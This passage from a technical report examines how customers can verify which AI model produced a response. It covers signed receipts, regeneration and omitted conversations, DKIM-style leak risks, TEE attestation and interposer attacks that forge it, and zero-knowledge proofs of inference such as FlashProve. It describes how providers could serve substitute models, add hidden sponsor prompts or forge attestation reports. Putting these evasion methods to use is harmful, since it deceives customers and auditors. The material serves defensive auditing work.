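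A signature can also make a false statement less likely. The IETF's *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, a design for signed records about software and other goods, argues that reputable issuers have a reason to review a statement carefully before they sign it. A reviewer asked what makes an issuer "reputable". That question matters a great deal for model providers, because a large company with known owners and long contracts has a lot to lose from signing a false statement, while an anonymous reseller could abandon a discredited key and register a new one the same day.

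Many customers do not suspect the provider. People install software updates because the publisher signed them, without any proof that the program does what the publisher says. A company that buys Claude through a reseller may likewise trust Anthropic and only want to know that the response came from there, and a signature is enough for that. Song is right that a signature isn't enough to catch a provider that cheats, and Flores does not dispute this. Under the signed-lie argument, a signature still gives some assurance against cheating, but only when the signer has a reputation to lose and somebody is likely to discover the lie.

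### What an accurate receipt leaves out

A receipt can also mislead when every statement in it is true.

A valid signature does not rule out a hidden system prompt. For example, a customer asks which laptop to buy, the provider adds an instruction to favour a sponsor's products, and the named model follows it. The receipt still contains the correct hash of the customer's request, the correct model name and the real answer. Guan states that AEX does not prove the absence of hidden prompts. The format allows a hash of the request the provider actually ran, but a provider that wants to hide an instruction can leave that hash out.

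**One model name can cover several configurations.** In the shadow-API audit, the resellers' Gemini-2.5-flash may have been the genuine model with a reduced reasoning budget. If so, a receipt naming that model would have been accurate. A provider could add the reasoning budget, the number format and a weight commitment to the signed fields. These would still be the provider's assertions, but they would be specific enough to be false, whereas a provider can dispute what a model name alone covers.

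A valid signature does not always show that a published conversation is complete. Suppose a novelist asks a model to play a fraudster, and a few messages later it explains how to deceive a pensioner. Someone who publishes only the last exchange makes the model look dangerous. If the receipt covers the whole request, and the request includes the earlier messages, readers can detect the omission because the shortened version will not match the hash. They cannot detect it if the signature covers only the response, as in Flores's first draft. They may also be unable to detect it if the service stores the conversation itself, so that each request contains only the newest message and a reference number.

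**Regeneration.** Suppose a seller wants a model to say that a contract is safe, but the model says so only 5% of the time. If the seller asks 50 times, the chance of getting that answer at least once is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92%. The seller then shows the buyer the genuine receipt for that answer and throws away the rest.

### Why more signatures do not reveal omissions

Signing more carefully cannot solve the regeneration problem. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives a short proof of the general point. If someone leaves an event out of a log, the remaining entries are identical to those in a world where the event never happened, so any check of their signatures or hash chains gives the same result in both worlds. In an experiment the paper cites, a hash chain over the log kept by an agent's own software flagged none of the 28 omissions and fabrications that researchers had inserted, while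 a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

The remedy is therefore a record that the person showing the receipts does not control alone. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for chat services, where users often edit prompts, regenerate answers and delete conversations. Each question and answer forms a link in a hash chain, and regenerating an answer starts a new branch while keeping the old one. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until a single root hash remains, joins the ends of all the branches in a conversation. A second tree joins all the conversations in the account, and both the user and the service sign its root. If the user deletes a conversation, the tree keeps a marker that still depends on its contents. The seller's 49 discarded answers would leave traces in the account record.

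Xing and colleagues' prototype took at most a few milliseconds for its main cryptographic operations and added 0.9% to the storage needed for 21 kilobytes of text. The larger problem is that the record covers only one account, so the seller could experiment in another. Users can also share a verified fragment of a conversation. The recipient then knows that nobody altered the fragment, but has to ask for the account record to see what surrounded it.

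Courts already handle such material. Xing and colleagues point to an affidavit in *United States v. Rinderknecht* that cited the defendant's ChatGPT queries as evidence of intent, and to lawsuits against Character Technologies and OpenAI in which plaintiffs submitted complete conversations. In all three, the records' authenticity depended on seized devices, admissions or trust in the platform's logs.

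The signed-lie argument is also weaker if the auditor can choose which answers to publish. An auditor might publish 100 signed answers that look nothing like the advertised model's, and the provider could reply that the auditor had made 10,000 requests and kept the strangest. To rule this out, the auditor could publish the full list of prompts and nonces before starting. If the provider signs only one response for each nonce, anyone can see whether the auditor has left any out.

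### Signed conversations after a leak

Anyone who holds a receipt can use it as proof, including a customer in court or a thief who takes it to a newspaper. Email has had this problem for years because of DKIM, on which Flores's seal is based. Mail servers need the signature only when a message arrives, but it stays in the mailbox, and anyone who steals the mail can use it to prove that the message is genuine. *KeyForge*, by Specter, Park and Green, describes how WikiLeaks used DKIM to authenticate messages stolen from the Democratic National Committee and from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, and how the Associated Press later released a tool for such checks. Jon Callas, one of DKIM's original authors, has called this effect an unintended design flaw.

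Journalists still rely on signatures to authenticate emails. *How Bloomberg News Vetted the Epstein Emails* (Bloomberg News, 2025) reported that cryptographic and other checks had strongly authenticated some of the thousands of emails Bloomberg had obtained from Jeffrey Epstein's correspondence. Bloomberg also found evidence that someone had deleted some of the emails, which a signature on the remaining ones could not have shown.

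People disagree about whether the effect is a fault. It has helped the public learn what powerful people wrote, and it makes forged leaks easier to reject. Specter and colleagues reply that it also rewards the theft of ordinary people's mail, and that email should have this property only if somebody deliberately chooses it. In a 2020 mailing-list discussion, Dave Crocker wrote that DKIM was meant for data in transit rather than data at rest. In his response, *DKIM key rotation best practice*, Brandon Long (2020) described publishing old private keys as a way to give people plausible deniability.

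Signed model responses would create the same problem for conversations that people may regard as more private than their email. Today, someone whose chat history leaks can say that the thief invented it. A receipt that covers the request would prove that the provider received those words and returned that answer. Storing only hashes would not help, since the thief has the text and can compute them. The receipt would not prove who typed the prompt unless it identified the account, but the text would often identify the person. Flores's original draft discusses privacy only for DNS lookups, which can reveal which providers a person uses. AEX limits the damage somewhat by creating a receipt only when the customer's software requests one.

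The simplest remedy from email is to change the signing key regularly and publish the old private key. Anyone can then forge an old message, so an old signature no longer proves anything. *DKIM* (2023) announced a tool, dkim-rotate, that does this automatically. KeyForge uses the same principle with a signature scheme that lets a server release the forging information for many past periods in a compact form. Its signatures also take 42% less bandwidth than DKIM's usual 2048-bit ones. A related design, TimeForge, replaces the signature on a message $m$ sent at time $t$ with a zero-knowledge proof of

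$$S(m) \lor T(t+\Delta),$$

which means that whoever made the proof had either the sender's signature on $m$ or a trusted timekeeper's stamp from later than $t+\Delta$. Until the delay $\Delta$ has passed, no such stamp exists, so the proof must have come from someone with the signature. Afterwards anyone can obtain a stamp and make the same proof for any message.

Delayed forgery protects against a thief who copies old mail, but not against one who reads new mail as it arrives and publishes it before the delay ends. For that case, Specter and colleagues suggest letting recipients obtain forged messages addressed to themselves. A thief with access to the account could then have forged the mail too, so the signature would not convince outsiders that the mail was genuine.

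Email's planned successor standard has not adopted these ideas. *DKIM2 Signatures* (Clayton, 2026), a November 2026 draft, rejects a signature made more than 14 days before the receiving server accepted the message. The rule is meant to make it harder to resend old signed mail in bulk, but if someone steals a mailbox years later, the signatures on messages that arrived on time still verify. *DKIM2 Best Practices* (Herr, 2026) recommends changing keys regularly but does not ask anyone to publish the old private keys.

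Proving a message's origin to its recipient alone would be easier for a model provider than for an email service. A mail server often does not know the final recipient or that recipient's keys, and cannot exchange extra messages with the recipient for every email. A model provider has an account for each direct customer and a live connection during the request. It could use a message authentication code, or a designated-verifier signature, which convinces only the chosen recipient because that recipient could have forged it. But if the provider lied, the customer could not use the signature as evidence to convince anyone else.

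Publishing old signing keys allows a compromise between lasting proof and privacy. Receipts would stop counting as proof after, say, 30 days unless the customer had put a hash of the receipt in a public log before the provider released the key. A company that expected a dispute could log its receipts, and someone asking about an illness could let theirs expire.

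## Can trusted hardware tie a signature to particular weights?

A provider can sign a false model name because it controls both the signing key and the model. Trusted hardware is meant to keep the key from the provider. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor mode that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including its operating system and administrators. On current servers, the isolated program is usually a confidential virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software, whose memory the processor encrypts. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Both provide hardware attestation, a signed report of the code the processor loaded.

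### From the chip maker's key to the response

The customer checks a chain of evidence that starts with a key it already trusts, the chip maker's public root key, which is built into the customer's software. The chip maker uses the matching private key to certify a separate signing key for each processor.

When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the first code that runs. This hash is the measurement, in outline

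$$M = H(F \,\|\, K \,\|\, L),$$

where $F$ is the firmware, $K$ is the operating system's core and startup files, and $L$ is the command line, a short list of settings that the operating system receives as it starts. If $L$ contains a commitment to the weights, different weights give a different $M$.

A program inside the TEE then creates a key pair. It keeps the private key $sk$ in protected memory and passes a hash of the public key $pk$ to the processor, which signs the report

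$$R = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_{\text{chip}},\; M \,\|\, H(pk) \,\|\, N).$$

Here $N$ is a nonce from the customer. Finally, the program uses $sk$ to sign the request and the response. The customer can now follow the chain from the root key to the processor's key, the report, the measurement and $pk$, and from there to the answer. If any link is missing, a dishonest provider can cheat:

| Missing link | What the provider could do |
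|---|---|
| Chip maker's root key | Invent a processor key and sign any report with it |
| Hardware report | Claim to use a TEE while running an ordinary server |
| Measurement of the software | Run altered serving code in a genuine TEE |
| Hash of the weights | Load a cheaper model into the approved serving code |
| Key created inside the TEE | Show one machine's report and answer from another |
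| Signature on the response | Replace the answer after it leaves the TEE |

### Why the measurement can miss the weights

The hash of the weights is easy to leave out, because the processor measures the machine as it starts and the serving software loads the weights from disk later. An engine such as vLLM can run many models, and its measurement would be the same whether it later loaded Llama-3.1-405B or the 70B version. A customer could therefore verify the chip, the code and the signature and still get a response from the cheaper 70B model.

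Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves open models from TEEs, describes a remedy called Modelwrap. It divides the weights into 4-kilobyte blocks and builds a Merkle tree over them, which gives a 32-byte root hash. The operating system receives this hash on its command line, so the measurement covers it. Whenever the serving engine reads a block, a standard Linux component called dm-verity checks the block against the root hash and returns an error if they don't match. The processor still measures only what is present at startup, but that now includes the root hash and the code that enforces it.

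Checking a signature on the model files only once, after download, would be weaker than using dm-verity, which checks them at every read. The provider controls the disk and could change its contents after a one-time check.

Most of the overhead comes at startup. In Tinfoil's tests, the hash tree added about 0.8% to storage, and packaging the 554 gigabytes of Kimi K2 took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. Loading a model from a fast disk took about 80% longer, but dm-verity adds no further overhead once the weights are in the graphics processor's memory.

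Anyone can check a public model by downloading the same version, running Modelwrap and comparing root hashes. With a private model, outsiders can check only that the hash stays the same. Cai and colleagues accept this as enough because a proprietary model's name is just an alias for particular weights. The check would expose an unannounced change to the weights, but if a provider committed to a quantised version on the first day and kept serving it, customers couldn't tell from the hash.

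The measurement can also cover things that an accurate receipt leaves out, such as the context window or a hidden system prompt, provided the program takes those settings only from measured files. Somebody has to read the code to confirm this and to look for bugs. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, points out that the hardware protects the environment and not the program inside it. A serving program with a bug like the one that put Thai characters into Claude's English answers would therefore pass every check in the chain.

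### Extending the chain to the GPU

Language models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate chips from the processor that runs the virtual machine. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and kept it in the newer Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200. In this mode the GPU encrypts its connection to the main processor and produces its own attestation report. Blackwell systems with several GPUs also encrypt the connections between the GPUs.

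Phala, a company whose service appears below, warns customers that a genuine GPU report does not by itself show which computer is using the GPU. In Tinfoil's system, measured startup code checks every GPU and refuses to start the service if a check fails. A customer who has verified that code can rely on its check of the GPUs, according to Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture*.

Published measurements of the slowdown vary widely. Cai and colleagues tested a small Llama model on an H100. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two other models on the same type of GPU. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested B200s. The table shows the loss of throughput (tokens generated per second across all users).

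| Source | Hardware | Model and load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | One H100 | Llama-3-8B, 1 request at a time | 15.4% |
| Cai and colleagues | One H100 | Llama-3-8B, 64 requests at once | 2.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | about 1.5% |
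| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | about 3% |

Wang and colleagues report their two losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower speed in confidential mode, not the ordinary speed used in the table. They also found that users waited 21.8% and 27.8% longer for the first token.

Asad and Grunseid attribute most of the avoidable slowdown to software. In confidential mode, each instruction sent to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because it travels over an encrypted channel. Their test program sent about 181 instructions per step of text generation. Sending them one at a time made a step take 2.41 times as long as in ordinary mode, while recording them in advance and sending them as one batch made it take only 1.04 times as long. The calculations on the GPU ran at nearly full speed in both cases. This explains how one B200 could lose 35 to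 39% with a serving engine as shipped and less than 1% after tuning.

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so they have an interest in reporting a small slowdown. But they ran each comparison on one machine and changed only the confidential settings, and the batching result gives a specific reason for the difference. Wang and colleagues didn't trace what caused the slowdown they measured, so it isn't clear how much tuning would reduce it. They suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity on a similar system, but a provider that tunes its software can probably reserve much less, at least on Blackwell.

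### The Berkeley audit's conditions

Cai and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, conclude that TEEs offer the most robust protection against a provider that substitutes models in software. Their main reservation is that providers have to adopt TEEs. They add that the serving program has to be open source, so that people can connect a measurement to code they have read. The program also has to create its keys inside the TEE, and customers need a reliable way to learn the right hash for the weights. Even then, customers have to trust the chip maker instead of the provider's honesty.

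Song objects to that exchange because the customer has to trust the chip maker's root keys, its firmware, and its ability to stop secrets from leaking through side channels such as memory traffic. Song adds that the method depends on particular GPUs and does not extend to TPUs or Trainium, Google's and Amazon's own AI chips.

### Checking a Phala receipt

Phala runs a gateway inside an Intel TDX virtual machine. The gateway passes requests to several providers that also use TEEs, and signs a receipt for each response. To verify one, the customer's software goes through five steps:

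1. It sends a nonce and gets back a hardware report on the gateway. It checks the report, the gateway's list of public keys and the measured description of the gateway's software.
2. It opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the server uses one of the keys from the report. Only then does it send the prompt.
3. After the response arrives, it downloads the receipt and verifies the signature with a key from the same list.
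4. It hashes the exact bytes it sent and received and compares the results with the hashes in the receipt.
5. It follows a reference in the receipt to a session record, which holds the gateway's evidence about the provider that answered. It checks that evidence and confirms that the session was valid at the time.

The last step matters because the receipt is only the gateway's statement about the provider. Phala's *TCB and Claims* lists the claims that the session record may contain. Each claim has a status (asserted, refuted or unknown) and a source, so a customer can tell what the hardware proved from what the provider merely published. One claim is that the weights and their quantisation match a reviewed origin. Phala describes this claim as "not generally proven" and advises customers to treat an unknown status as unproven.

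Phala's suggested acceptance policy does not require the claim about weights, so a customer could follow it, verify a receipt correctly and still not know which weights produced the answer. The receipt would show that a genuine gateway had sent this request to a provider whose TEE passed its checks. That is far more than a plain signature shows, but it would not rule out the 70B model.

The hardware report contains a hash of the gateway's software, but a dishonest operator could run malicious software and report its hash accurately. Phala's *TypeScript SDK*, the guide to its verification software, therefore tells customers to obtain a reviewed list of acceptable hashes and never to copy one from the service they are checking. Phala publishes each release with its hash and the file needed to recompute it, normally at least three days before use, but someone independent still has to review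 the release. The verification software does not check whether the gateway runs a production or a development version of the operating system, so the customer needs a separate tool for that.

Ordinary programs can call Phala's service without checking anything, and even the verification library checks receipts only if the developer tells it to. Phala also offers a proxy, a program that runs between the customer's application and the gateway and automatically checks every receipt, but only after the response has been delivered.

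### How Tinfoil covers the weights

Tinfoil fills the gap that Phala leaves by listing the root hash of the weights in a configuration file and putting a hash of that file on the measured command line. An automated process on GitHub, the code-hosting site, calculates each release's expected measurement and records it in Sigstore, a public log that nobody can edit without detection. Before sending a prompt, the customer's software checks that the hardware report leads back to AMD's root key, that the measurement matches the one in the log, and that the connection ends at a key held inside the TEE.

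This first TEE contains a router rather than the model. The router's measured code includes a fixed list that maps each model's name to a public repository. The router checks each model server's hardware report against the latest release in that repository and rejects any server that doesn't match. Tinfoil's unprotected systems give the router the servers' addresses but cannot change which repository a name refers to.

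However, Tinfoil could publish a new release with different weights under the same name, and the router would accept it. The change would be visible only to someone who checked the log. A customer who needs one exact model has to calculate its root hash independently and compare it with the release.

The two services also leave different evidence. Tinfoil convinces its customer through an encrypted connection that uses shared keys, so a saved conversation proves little to anyone else. A third party can verify Phala's signed receipts, but they usually don't prove which weights were used. A receipt in the *AIR v1* format could give a third party evidence of the weights too, because one signature covers a hash of the model, hashes of the input and output, and the attestation data. That evidence would still depend on the program inside the TEE recording the hash of the weights it actually loaded.

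### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks that undermine the start of the chain. All three use an interposer, a small device that fits between a memory module and its slot. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, but current server designs encrypt the same data at the same address identically every time, so someone who can see the encrypted traffic can recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them.

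WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used an interposer to watch the memory of SGX, Intel's older type of TEE, which protects single programs. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, instead redirected memory addresses, which let the attackers read and change protected data. According to Intel (2025), both methods can expose SGX attestation keys. KU Leuven said the Battering RAM device cost less than €50.

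In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the WireTap approach to newer servers with DDR5 memory. They built the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such a set-up. The attack required them to fit the device to the server and control the server's operating system. They extracted the key that certifies an Intel server's attestation reports, even though the server's security status was fully up to date. With that key, they could sign TDX reports for software that was not running in a TEE.

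Forged reports break the guarantee that matters most for model identity, because a provider could claim any measurement, including one that covers the right weights, and run something else. Chuang and colleagues showed a version of this for AI. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own and passed the checks for a language-model front end that had no TEE protection. The front end relied on dstack, Phala's software for running programs inside TDX, and they report that the attack works against every application that uses dstack.

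On AMD servers, researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. A provider that extracted its response-signing key this way could keep the genuine hardware report and sign another model's answers outside the trusted execution environment.

Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel said its protection did not cover physical attacks of this kind and that it did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. It pointed to an integrity setting on its newer processors that helps against Battering RAM's redirection, and told customers to check how well a platform is physically protected. Intel kept the same position after the TEE.fail attack, in a statement also titled *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD also plans no mitigations, because it considers physical attacks out of scope (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5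 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change how existing processors encrypt memory.

Nearly a year later, Sakurai (*TEE Anchor*, 2026) still thought it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes. Software attacks have also continued. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting the secret behind the attestation key of an AMD EPYC Milan chip without any physical device. So guarding the building is necessary but may not be enough on every processor.

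### When the provider owns the machine

A TEE protects against a remote intruder better than a plain signature does. An intruder who breaks into the host machine and replaces the weights on disk will cause read errors, and cannot copy the signing key, unless they also have a software attack on the processor.

A provider that owns its servers is much harder to guard against. It has as much time as it needs to open the case, fit an interposer and change the operating system. *AMD SEV-SNP* describes how, in most clouds, one company both houses the hardware and runs the software that manages the virtual machines. AMD's design is meant to protect customers from that company's software, but it assumes the company will not attack the hardware. A customer who suspects the provider of cheating has little reason to make that assumption.

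An attestation report contains no evidence of where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that an operator can produce a valid report while secretly running the work on hardware it physically controls. Once someone has extracted a key from one Intel processor, they can use it to sign false reports for workloads running anywhere.

The main response has been to check who controls each machine. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign a certificate naming a particular machine, and AMD can certify a report-signing key for a particular cloud company. Sakurai proposes a more general version, in which any organisation can sign certificates for the unique identifiers of its processors, and customers accept a hardware report only if it comes from a listed chip. The check added about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel systems. An attacker who stole a key from a server at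 home could not use it to pose as a large cloud, because a forged report would still carry the identifier of that server's chip.

But the certificate is only as trustworthy as the organisation that signs it. Sakurai assumes that attackers cannot physically reach that organisation's machines. If the provider owns the machines and signs the certificates, this assumption leaves out the attacker the customer is worried about, the provider itself.

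A provider can offer better evidence by renting TEEs from a separate cloud company. The provider then controls the software but has no physical access to the hardware, so it would need the cloud company's help to cheat with an interposer. The customer has to trust both the chip maker and the cloud company, and has to get the cloud company's list of processors from a source other than the provider.

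Attestation still makes cheating harder for a provider with its own data centres. The provider could sign a false model name with one line of code, but forging a hardware report takes equipment, skill and probably several employees, any of whom might reveal it. However, the equipment costs $1,000, far less than the provider could save by serving a smaller model to millions of customers. To convince a customer who is worried about forgery, the provider would have to let outsiders guard its machines or produce a proof of inference, which does not depend on a trusted chip.

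## Can a provider prove the computation without revealing the weights?

A proof of inference shows by mathematics alone that a response came from particular weights. The provider publishes a weight commitment $c$ once. After a response, it produces a file that convinces anyone who checks it of the statement

$$\exists\, W, r:\quad c = H(r \,\|\, W) \quad\text{and}\quad y = F(W, x).$$

In words, there are weights $W$ and a random string $r$ that match the commitment, and the agreed program $F$ turns those weights and the prompt $x$ into the response $y$.

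Checking the computation by rerunning it would require the provider to publish the weights $W$, and most customers lack the hardware to run the model. A useful proof therefore has to take much less computation to check than running the model does. It should also be zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals nothing except that the statement is true. Cryptographers call a short proof of this kind, which the prover sends as a single message, a zkSNARK.

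### From a model to equations

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. In each layer, the computer multiplies a table of activations (the intermediate numbers for each token) by a table of weights. Between these multiplications, it rounds numbers and applies functions such as the exponential.

Proof systems do this arithmetic in a finite field. The simplest kind contains the whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$, where $p$ is prime, and results wrap around like hours on a clock. If $p = 101$, then $60 + 50 = 9$. Proofs rely on the fact that two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points of the field, so evaluating both at a random point will almost certainly give different values if the field is large.

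Wrapping could also let a dishonest provider cheat, because an equation can hold in the field and be false for ordinary integers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system with a prime of about $2^{31}$. A sum of $2^{15}$ products of 8-bit numbers can already reach about $2^{29}$, so the system has to prove bounds on the numbers as well as the equations between them.

Functions like the exponential are hard to express as equations, so the prover instead shows that every input-output pair it used appears in a fixed public table. Sable needs about 108 billion of these table lookups to prove 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model.

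### A matrix product with numbers

For matrix products, many systems use the sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992. Suppose $A$ holds the activations of two tokens and $B$ holds the weights:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The provider claims that $C$ is the product. The verifier, which is the customer's checking software, picks two random numbers, say $r=3$ and $s=5$. It multiplies the two rows of $C$ by $1-r=-2$ and $r=3$, multiplies the two columns by $1-s=-4$ and $s=5$, and adds everything up:

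$$(-2)(-4)\,19+(-2)(5)\,22+(3)(-4)\,43+(3)(5)\,50=166\equiv 65 \pmod{101}.$$

Combining the rows of $A$ in the same way gives $(7, 8)$, and combining the columns of $B$ gives $(10, 12)$. This reduces the claim about the whole matrix $C$ to a claim about one sum. If $C$ is correct, $7\cdot 10+8\cdot 12$ must also equal 166, and it does.

Here the sum has two terms, but in a real model it has thousands, and sumcheck lets the verifier avoid adding them. The numbers 7 and 8 are the values of the line $a(k)=7+k$ at $k=0$ and $k=1$, and 10 and 12 are the values of $b(k)=10+2k$. The provider multiplies the lines and sends the result:

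$$g(k)=a(k)\,b(k)=70+24k+2k^2.$$

The verifier first checks that $g(0)+g(1)\equiv 65$. Then it picks another random number, say $k=4$, and compares $g(4)$ with the product of the true lines at that point, $a(4)\,b(4)=11\cdot 18$. Both equal 198, or 97 in the field, so the proof passes.

Suppose the provider cheats by writing 51 in the last corner of $C$. The combined value becomes 181, or 80 in the field, and the correct $g$ no longer adds up to it. The provider could invent a polynomial that does, such as $g'(k)=70+24k+17k^2$. But $g'(4)\equiv 34$, while the true lines still give 97, so the check fails. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so this false polynomial would have passed for at most two of the 101 possible choices of $k$.

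A longer sum takes more rounds, each of which halves the number of terms. With $n$ rounds and polynomials of degree $d$, a false claim passes with probability at most $nd/|\mathbb{F}|$, where $|\mathbb{F}|$ is the size of the field. Sable draws the random numbers for this step from an extension field of about $2^{124}$ elements. A product over 5,120 terms, the width of the model Solberg tested, takes 13 rounds with $d = 2$, so the bound is $26/2^{124}$.

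The provider must commit to its claims before it learns the random numbers, or it could choose errors that cancel out. In practice, the provider computes each "random" number without exchanging messages with the verifier, by hashing everything it has written so far. The verifier later repeats the hashing.

The verifier still needs the values $a(4)$ and $b(4)$. The value $b(4)$ is a combination of weights, and the provider proves it against the commitment. For this proof, systems such as Sable encode the weights with an error-correcting code and commit to the result with a Merkle tree instead of a plain hash. The code spreads each weight over the whole encoding, so random spot checks reveal a wrong value. The value $a(4)$ is a combination of activations from the previous layer, so it becomes the next claim to check, at that layer. The verifier works backwards in this way from the response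 to the prompt, which it already knows.

### Hiding the witness

The weights and activations together are the witness, the data that the prover knows and the verifier does not. The protocol so far does not hide the witness, because the coefficients of $g$ depend on $B$ and each spot check reveals a little of the encoded weights.

Sable is not zero-knowledge. Each proof opens every column of encoded weights at 153 random places, and a client who collects half of a column's encoding over many proofs can reconstruct the whole column. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would let a client recover every weight by linear algebra, and recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public.

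The prover can make its messages safe by adding a random mask. Before the sumcheck starts, it commits to a random polynomial, such as $m(k)=31+5k+60k^2$, and states that $m(0)+m(1)\equiv 26$. The verifier then picks a random multiplier, such as 2. The prover sends $g+2m$, which is $31+34k+21k^2$ in the field, and the verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to $65+2\cdot 26\equiv 16$. The check passes, and the random coefficients of $m$ hide those of $g$. A full system also has to hide totals such as 65 and final values such as $b(4)$, and it mixes random padding into the encoded weights so that the spot checks reveal nothing useful.

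### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced FlashProve on 2 November. It is an open-source research prototype by eight authors from Anthropic, the Swiss university EPFL, MIT, the proof-system company StarkWare and other organisations. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters.

Maverick is a mixture of experts. Each expert layer contains 128 alternative blocks of weights, and a small router picks one for each token, alongside a shared block that every token uses. A token therefore passes through only about 17 billion parameters. According to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), an account of the technical report, FlashProve proves the computation only for the blocks that ran. It also proves that the router chose correctly, without revealing the choice.

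The provider first encodes the weights and computes the commitment, which takes about 39 minutes on one H100. Customers download about 6.5 megabytes once. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches, which is about the same number of requests at 24 per batch. The limit presumably exists because each batch opens more of the encoded weights and the padding can hide only a limited number of openings. At the published speed, one H100 would take almost five years to reach the limit, but a thousand of them sharing a commitment would take less than two days.

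For each request, the provider records the matrix products, rounding steps and other operations, and proves that they used the committed weights. 杨 (2026) reports about 2,000 sumchecks per inference in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*. The 232 gigabytes of weights do not fit on one GPU, so the prover keeps them in the host computer's memory, of which it needs about 290 gigabytes, and loads them onto the GPU one segment at a time. The proof system's security depends on hash functions, which should make it resistant to quantum computers.

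The main measurements come from one H100 with 24 processor cores. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) takes several of them from the performance guide in the project's repository.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving one 1,024-token request alone | about 58 seconds |
| Proving 24 such requests together | about 223 seconds, or 110 tokens per second |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 MB |
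| Checking one proof on a CPU | 17 seconds with 24 threads, 21 seconds with one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary serving | about 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

Batching helps because all the requests in a batch share the queries to the weight commitment. A batch of 64 reached 123 tokens per second, but the guide marks that setting as unreliable on cards with 80 gigabytes of memory.

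The last row compares proving in FlashProve with prefill, the stage in which a model reads a text in one pass, in vLLM. The comparison is per GPU, with vLLM running an 8-bit floating-point version of Maverick on eight H100s. Writing a reply token by token takes more GPU time than reading the same number of tokens, so the ratio of proving time to the total GPU time for a long reply should be lower. It would still be far too high for a busy service to prove every answer. With a batch of 24, proving takes about nine seconds of H100 time per 1,024-token request.

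The provider can send the reply immediately and prove the computation later on separate machines. The customer then doesn't have to wait for the proof, but may act on a tampered answer before the proof fails. If an attacker used the answer to leak secrets, detecting the tampering later doesn't undo the leak.

### One output token per proof

The rate of 110 tokens per second counts every token in the 1,024-token window, including the prompt. In the main test, each proof confirmed that the committed model gave the highest score to a single output token, the one directly after the prompt, so the H100 proved about one output token every nine seconds.

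FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply. This took no measurably longer, at about 39 reply tokens per second. The extra checks add little work because the reply already exists, so one pass over the prompt and reply together gives the model's scores at every position. The prover only has to compare more of those scores with the tokens the customer received.

Under the default setting, a proof for a 500-token reply would leave 499 tokens unchecked, and an intruder could insert malicious code at the fiftieth token without affecting the proof. One matching token is also weak evidence that the provider did not substitute a similar model. In Solberg's tests, an 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the 16-bit original at 95.5% of positions. A provider that proves every response has little reason to exploit this, since making the proof requires running the committed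 model anyway, but it would have more reason if it proved only a random share of responses.

Neither setting checks sampling. Many services choose tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, but the default proof covers only greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest score. The every-token setting applies a looser test than greedy choice, according to Solberg, but doesn't check that the provider drew the tokens fairly. A provider could generate several replies and send the one it preferred. It could also cut a reply short, and the proof would still verify for the shortened reply.

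The limit of 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 English words, rules out long documents and most programming work for now. Raising it will increase the computation per token, because the computation for attention, the step that relates each token to all earlier ones, grows with the square of the length. FlashProve also reveals the model's architecture, though not its weights, so a provider that keeps the number and size of its layers secret could not use it unchanged.

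The proof connects a response to a commitment but, as with attested hardware, somebody still has to connect the commitment to a model's name. Pogorelec points out that outside evaluators currently can't confirm that customers get the model that was tested. If evaluators required proofs during their tests, they could publish the commitment beside the scores, and customers could check that their own responses carry the same commitment.

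### The paper, the Lean protocol and the running code

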